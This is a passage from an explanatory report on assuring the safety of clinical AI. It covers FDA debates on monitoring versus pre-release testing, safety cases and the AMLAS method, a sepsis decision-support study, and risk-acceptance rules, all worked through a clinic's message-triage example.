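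Supporters can point to problems that appear only in use. TORTUS's second safeguard did well in virtual testing but made little difference in practice, and more virtual tests of the same kind might never have revealed that. At the FDA's 2024 meeting, Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics proposed that makers keep checking performance with synthetic data and automated grading in exchange for fewer requirements before release. This would benefit his firm's clients, who make devices.

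According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association suggested that detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, could streamline clearance.

The strongest objection is that patients bear the risk while evidence accumulates. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen told the 2024 committee that some generative AI devices should be presumed to belong to the highest risk class or face more rigorous approval. He also wanted strong monitoring, but not in exchange for less testing.

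It is also unclear whether the monitoring would be good enough. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, welcomed the FDA's attention to it but told MedTech Dive that current standards are "still looser than they should be". Kayla Cristales, an attorney at Haynes Boone, expects the agency to rely heavily on companies for updates. Thomas Maddox, a speaker at the 2024 meeting, warned that smaller and rural hospitals often lack the data systems for extensive monitoring.

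Device makers have resisted new monitoring duties. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that industry groups told the FDA, in response to an earlier request for comments, that existing quality controls were sufficient. If the FDA reduced testing before release and kept the same controls afterwards, patients would lose protection and get nothing in return.

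Withdrawing a bad tool can also be slow. If the clinic has reassigned the staff who used to read its messages, it can't easily find the 167 hours a month needed to go back to reading them all. A device may work well at some hospitals and badly at others. Thomas Radman asked at the 2024 meeting whether poor results at one site should lead to a full recall, and the discussion produced no simple rule.

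Lenz doubts that the FDA would go through with the trade. Its guidance already allows monitoring data to fill some gaps in the evidence on effectiveness, but in her experience the device centre has been reluctant to use that option.

Fewer patients are exposed to a bad tool when clinics share their results. Suppose 500 clinics adopt the message tool, it has a 5% miss rate from the start, and each clinic reviews a random 5% of messages on the day they arrive. The CUSUM raises an alarm after about 50 reviewed urgent messages on average. If the clinics pool their results, this takes less than a day, and the tool misses about 40 more urgent messages than it would have at a 1% miss rate. If each clinic keeps its results to itself, detection takes five months on average, and the extra misses total about 20,000 across all the clinics.

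A limited release would reduce the risk further. Steven Posnack suggested at the 2024 meeting that devices could go through a "prescale" phase, in which a small number of sites use them before a national launch. The case for accepting less evidence before release is much stronger if sites have to pool their results and the product can't spread until those results are good.

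## Combining the evidence into a decision

The clinic now has a test in which the tool missed none of 300 urgent messages, an estimate of how often a delay harms a patient, an assumption about how many misses staff correct, and a plan for monitoring. To decide whether to use the tool, it can combine these in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

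Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators set goals and left operators to show how they met them. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) notes that the NHS standards DCB0129, for makers of health software, and DCB0160, for organisations that deploy it, require documents such as a safety case and a hazard log.

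### The parts of a safety case

The top claim names the system, its purpose and its setting. For the message tool, the claim might be that the current version is acceptably safe for putting adult patients' messages in order at this clinic, provided staff read every message by closing time. The claim includes the setting because it can matter more than the choice of model. In their radiology test, Wind and colleagues found that the material a model received explained more of the variation in every safety measure than the model's family did.

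The top claim rests on smaller ones, such as "the tool misses no more than 1% of urgent messages", and those rest on evidence. An argument has to explain why the evidence supports each claim. The clean test supports the 1% claim only if its 300 messages resemble the ones the clinic receives and the supplier hasn't changed the model since. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published template for advanced general-purpose AI for omitting this step. The template goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

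A good case also lists its defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim if true. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for recording them, and the researchers held two workshops where outside experts looked for more. One defeater for the message tool is that staff may stop reading unmarked messages once they trust the labels.

### The AMLAS method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. The method has six stages:

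1. Scoping: decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Requirements: turn those into something testers can measure, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. Data: show that the training and test data suit those requirements.
4. Learning: build the model and justify the choices made along the way.
5. Verification: test the model on data the developers did not use to build it.
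6. Deployment: test the component inside the full system.

At the end of each stage, developers fill in a standard argument with the evidence from that stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of evidence. If a test fails, the team may have to return to an earlier stage, even to the requirements.

AMLAS does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the team has to get that figure from domain experts or regulations. Hawkins and colleagues also wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model has little evidence to offer for the data and learning stages, because it didn't choose the data or train the model. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* adds that methods of this kind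 don't fully cover how clinicians and AI work together. Under AMLAS, teams should allow for human checks and automation bias when they set the component's requirements, but they have to find out for themselves how good those checks are.

### The sepsis treatment system

An early clinical use of AMLAS was for the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It is not a language model. It learned from intensive care records by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for decisions that lead to good outcomes, in this case survival at 90 days. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues worked with expert clinicians to define four decisions that are probably dangerous, then counted how often doctors had made them.

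| Probably dangerous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which doctors did this |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressors and little or no fluid for very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

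In three of the four situations, the original AI Clinician recommended fewer of these decisions than doctors had made, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty for each dangerous decision. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 such decisions, the original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained one recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors.

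The retraining shows that developers can turn a clinical hazard into a requirement and then change the model to meet it more often. It doesn't show that patients would do better, because nobody received the recommended doses. Festor and colleagues estimated from the records that, on the system's own reward scale, the original system's decisions would score 99.5, the retrained system's 90 and the doctors' 0. But these scores depend on how the researchers set the rewards, and the researchers did not assess what happened to patients after the decisions they had labelled safe or unsafe. Doctors' 54% rate in the first row suggests that some of the "dangerous" decisions were deliberate. The records probably still included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat. The retrained system still recommended a dangerous decision at 1.9% of decision points. A fixed rule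 that blocked those doses, like UpDoc's cap on insulin changes, would have stopped all of them.

Festor and colleagues called their approach necessary but not sufficient and left data management and testing in hospitals for other work. Four years later, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still found that most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid management came from old records and that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

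### Safety cases for language models

Complete published safety cases for clinical language models are hard to find. Habli and colleagues offer a framework with four connected arguments about ethics, the whole system, models trained for a specific purpose, and general-purpose models. A company that builds on a foundation model could use the developer's own tests and attempts to break the model as evidence for the last argument. It would still have to argue separately that the finished product is safe in a clinic.

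*Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025) comes closer to a worked example. The thesis classifies the ways such agents fail, derives safety requirements for the system, the model and its data, and builds a case for the safety of an agent in use in NHS hospitals. It covers machine-learning agents in general, not language models in particular. Tests of the model and interviews with people involved suggested that the method helps find failures that depend on the setting, but this does not establish that it reduces harm.

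The method's first step, listing the hazards, is difficult with open-ended models. Under European device law, makers are expected to define, estimate, reduce and monitor each risk. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general abilities of language models conflict with this approach, even after a company has adapted a model to one medical task. Restricting the message tool to three labels avoids most of this problem, so a short safety case for it is possible.

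### One set of evidence, two verdicts

Suppose the clinic decides, before seeing any results, that it will accept missed messages harming at most one patient a year on average. This limit is illustrative, like the clinic's other figures. The clinic receives 2,400 urgent messages a year. When one is missed and nobody corrects the mistake in time, the delay harms the patient in 10% of cases.

If the tool sorts the queue and staff correct 90% of its misses, it can miss 100 urgent messages a year, or about 4.2%, before the expected number of patients harmed reaches one. If the tool closes messages and nobody corrects its misses, it can miss only ten, or 0.42%. The tool missed none of the 300 urgent messages in the test, which showed that its miss rate is no higher than 1%. This is enough evidence to use the tool for sorting messages, but not for closing them.

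For closing, the clinic would need about 720 urgent messages without a miss, and it would have to read about 36,000 messages to find them. Showing that closing is as safe as sorting would take 3,000 urgent messages. The clinic needs fewer because the ceiling allows more harm than sorting is expected to cause.

The next table tests both versions against the main doubts, using the 1% miss rate unless the row says otherwise.

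| Assumption | Patients harmed a year, sorting | Patients harmed a year, closing |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| A delay harms 30% of patients, not 10% | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Staff correct half of the misses, not 90% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| An update raises the miss rate to 5% for a year | 1.2 | 12 |

Closing exceeds the ceiling in every row. Sorting stays below it even if delays are three times as harmful as expected, but not if staff correct only half of the misses or a bad update goes unnoticed for long.

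The clinic therefore needs evidence about its staff as well as its tool. It could plant 20 invented urgent messages, labelled "routine", in the ordinary queue over several weeks. If staff found 18 in time, the clinic could be 95% confident that they correct at least 72% of misses. For sorting to stay under the ceiling, staff must correct 58% of misses, or 86% if a delay harms 30% of patients, so this result would be sufficient only under the assumption of less harm.

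Bad updates are also much easier to notice when the tool only sorts, because staff read every message and can record each urgent one the tool failed to mark. The alarm described earlier took five months because nurses saw only ten urgent messages a month in their sample. With all 200, it would go off within a week or two, though the clinic would have to raise the threshold, since otherwise there would be a false alarm every three months. If the tool closes messages itself, the clinic has only the sample, and about four more patients would be harmed before the alarm went off.

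The sorting version can also turn into the closing version without anyone deciding to change it. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) describes a similar risk with software that only alerts doctors to possible strokes. If doctors find that the alerts are usually right, they may begin to treat them as a diagnosis, a use nobody has tested. At the clinic, staff who find nothing urgent in the ordinary queue for weeks may start leaving it until the next day, and the safety case would then no longer apply, even though the tool was the same.

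### Four rules for accepting the risk that remains

The clinic's ceiling is one of several rules for deciding how much risk to accept once the safeguards are in place. Lenz noted that the FDA's discussion paper does not address where such limits should come from. The choice of rule can reverse the decision about whether to rely on the system.

| Rule | Who applies it | Who sets the number | Effect of uncertainty |
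|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling | Regulators of industrial hazards, or a clinic for itself | The regulator or the clinic | The highest plausible risk has to be under the ceiling |
| No worse than current care | Hospitals replacing an existing service | Current results, plus a margin somebody chooses | Both the old and the new risk need measuring |
| Reduced as far as practicable | European device law and British workplace law, in different forms | Nobody; each extra safeguard needs its own judgement | Favours adding cheap safeguards |
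| Benefit outweighs risk | Device regulators, especially for new kinds of product | Reviewers, case by case | A large benefit can justify a less certain risk |

A ceiling is simple to check, but it doesn't account for the harm that occurs without the tool. In the earlier example, delays harm about 48 patients a year on weekends, when nobody reads the portal. A tool that sent most urgent patients to hospital would cut that to about ten. That is nearly ten times the clinic's ceiling, but the tool would prevent about 38 injuries a year. Under the rule of "no worse than current care", the clinic would switch it on.

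That rule can be too generous, because a badly run service sets a low standard. The FDA's 510(k) route also relies on a comparison, but it compares a product with an older device rather than with the care patients would otherwise get.

British workplace law allows an employer to stop adding safeguards when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk avoided. European device law requires makers to reduce risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. If the closing version hands staff the tenth of messages on which it is least confident, the earlier figures imply that this would take 17 hours of work a month and prevent about 0.12 injuries, or one for every 140 hours. Handing over a second tenth would take nearly 560 hours for each injury prevented. Handing over the first tenth would be hard to refuse under either law, but the second is open to argument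 under British law. With only the first tenth handed over, closing would harm about 0.96 patients a year. This is just under the ceiling, but it would exceed it if delays harmed 11% of patients instead of 10%.

Weighing benefit against risk could even favour closing every routine message. Suppose staff spent the 163 hours saved each month phoning patients on the waiting list, and this prevented five injuries a year, twice the expected harm. But the patients who benefit would not be the ones whose messages go unread, and the clinic would have tested its estimate of the harm much more carefully than its estimate of the benefit.

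The FDA has moved towards tolerating more uncertainty under this rule. Kim quotes a policy document in which the agency treats patients' lack of access to a potentially life-saving treatment as a safety concern in itself. The agency says the benefits may outweigh greater uncertainty about the risks, given safeguards such as labelling. Kim doubts that labels help much here, because nobody can write a useful warning about an untested device.

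Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for a limit: the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the views of people who know the setting, including users. For the message tool, users should include patients, because they suffer any injuries, while the supplier gains from a loose limit and the clinic's managers gain from the hours saved.

### Narrower uses and stopping rules

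A clinic that rejects one use of a tool can still approve a narrower use that has good enough evidence. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* found that all the evidence on the safety of language models in diabetes concerned note-writing and information tools for clinicians. Companies, meanwhile, were under commercial pressure to offer products to patients. On that evidence, a hospital could let a model summarise guidelines for its doctors but not advise patients on insulin.

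Suppose the clinic lets the tool close only the 2,000 messages a month that it classes as purely administrative. Nurses read 15,000 past messages that the tool put in this class and find none urgent. By the rule of three, no more than one in 5,000 is urgent, so the tool would close at most 0.4 urgent messages a month. The expected harm would be about one patient every two years, which is within the ceiling. Reading the past messages takes 250 hours, and letting the tool close new ones saves 33 hours a month, so the clinic recovers the time in under eight months.

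In a staged release, the clinic also has to set the conditions for moving to the next stage and for stopping in advance, because people can explain away almost any bad result afterward. They might dismiss one missed message because its spelling was odd and another because the patient always exaggerates, until they have dismissed them all.

A stopping rule should rely on signals that appear early and often. Suppose the clinic decides to stop using the tool if it receives a report in the first six months that the tool has harmed a patient. The closing version would harm 1.2 patients on average in that time. But if only one injury in five leads to a report, there is a 79% chance that no report arrives and the clinic keeps using the tool. A much better rule is to stop if staff find fewer than 15 of 20 planted messages. This would happen about 1% of the time if staff still correct 90% of misses,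 and 98% of the time if they correct only half.

The rule also has to specify who can switch the tool off and what happens next. Staff using the sorting version go back to reading messages in the order they arrive. The rule works for the closing version only if the clinic has kept enough staff to resume handling the messages that day.

### Does AI belong in device law?

Kim thinks regulators are wrong to try to fit medical AI into rules for devices. Reviewers can judge a catheter from its shape and materials, but they can't judge a neural network from its design, because networks with the same design can behave very differently. In one experiment Kim cites, researchers retrained a language model several times, changing only the random starting values of its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

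Of 1,247 AI-enabled devices, 1,195 (96%) reached the American market through 510(k), which clears a device by comparing it with an earlier product. That earlier product often did not use AI. Only 16 devices were in the highest risk class. Software that analyses snoring is in the same class as software that assesses strokes. Kim also cites a review in which 70 of 86 AI systems for radiology did worse on data from outside the datasets used to develop them.

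Kim considers three remedies. Congress could tighten the device rules. The FDA could regulate AI as it does drugs, whose effects reviewers also have to establish by experiment. Or the FDA could open a new centre for medical AI, which Kim prefers in the long run. He accepts that drug regulation fits AI imperfectly, partly because the FDA's drug reviewers would have to gain expertise in AI.

Kim's evidence counts more against 510(k) than against device law as a whole. IDx-DR, the autonomous eye test, is legally a device, and its maker ran a trial of 900 people with targets set in advance. Two of Kim's proposals would also work within device law. One would require an AI product to perform at least as well as its predecessor on recent data it was not trained on. The other would let the FDA refuse a product because of uses beyond the one its maker states. The clinic would not learn from a change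 in legal category whether its staff still read unmarked messages.

### Arguments written to reach a yes

A maker that has already decided to sell a product can write a safety case to justify that decision, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". Habli and colleagues accept that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise, a danger that a British review highlighted after the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They also report critics' complaint that little robust evidence shows safety cases work, and say people adopt them because they seem sensible.

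Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case starts with the design and continues until the product's withdrawal, so that it can change what engineers build. They criticise developers of advanced AI for writing their cases mostly at release, when the argument amounts to saying that tests found nothing wrong. A hospital usually first considers a product at release too, and can't change its design. But it can set its limit before it sees the results, and ask someone who had no part in choosing the product to look for defeaters. An argument that could only have ended in approval is worth very little, but the clinic's argument at least rejected one of the two versions.

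By contrast, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce worries that badly set requirements will keep useful tools from patients. It wants makers to show where a system performs reliably, where it doesn't, what remains uncertain and which safeguards are needed. That covers most of what a safety case contains, so the dispute is largely about how much evidence to require.

The harm done by waiting for more evidence depends on the care patients get in the meantime. If the clinic spends two months collecting 300 urgent messages before it uses the tool on weekends, about six patients will be harmed whom the tool would have protected. Fourteen urgent messages without a miss would be enough to show that the tool misses fewer than 20%, and nurses could find those in a few days. On weekdays, staff already read every message. If weekday delays harm 1.2 patients a year without the tool and 0.24 with it, two more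 months of testing would result in an average of 0.16 additional patients harmed.
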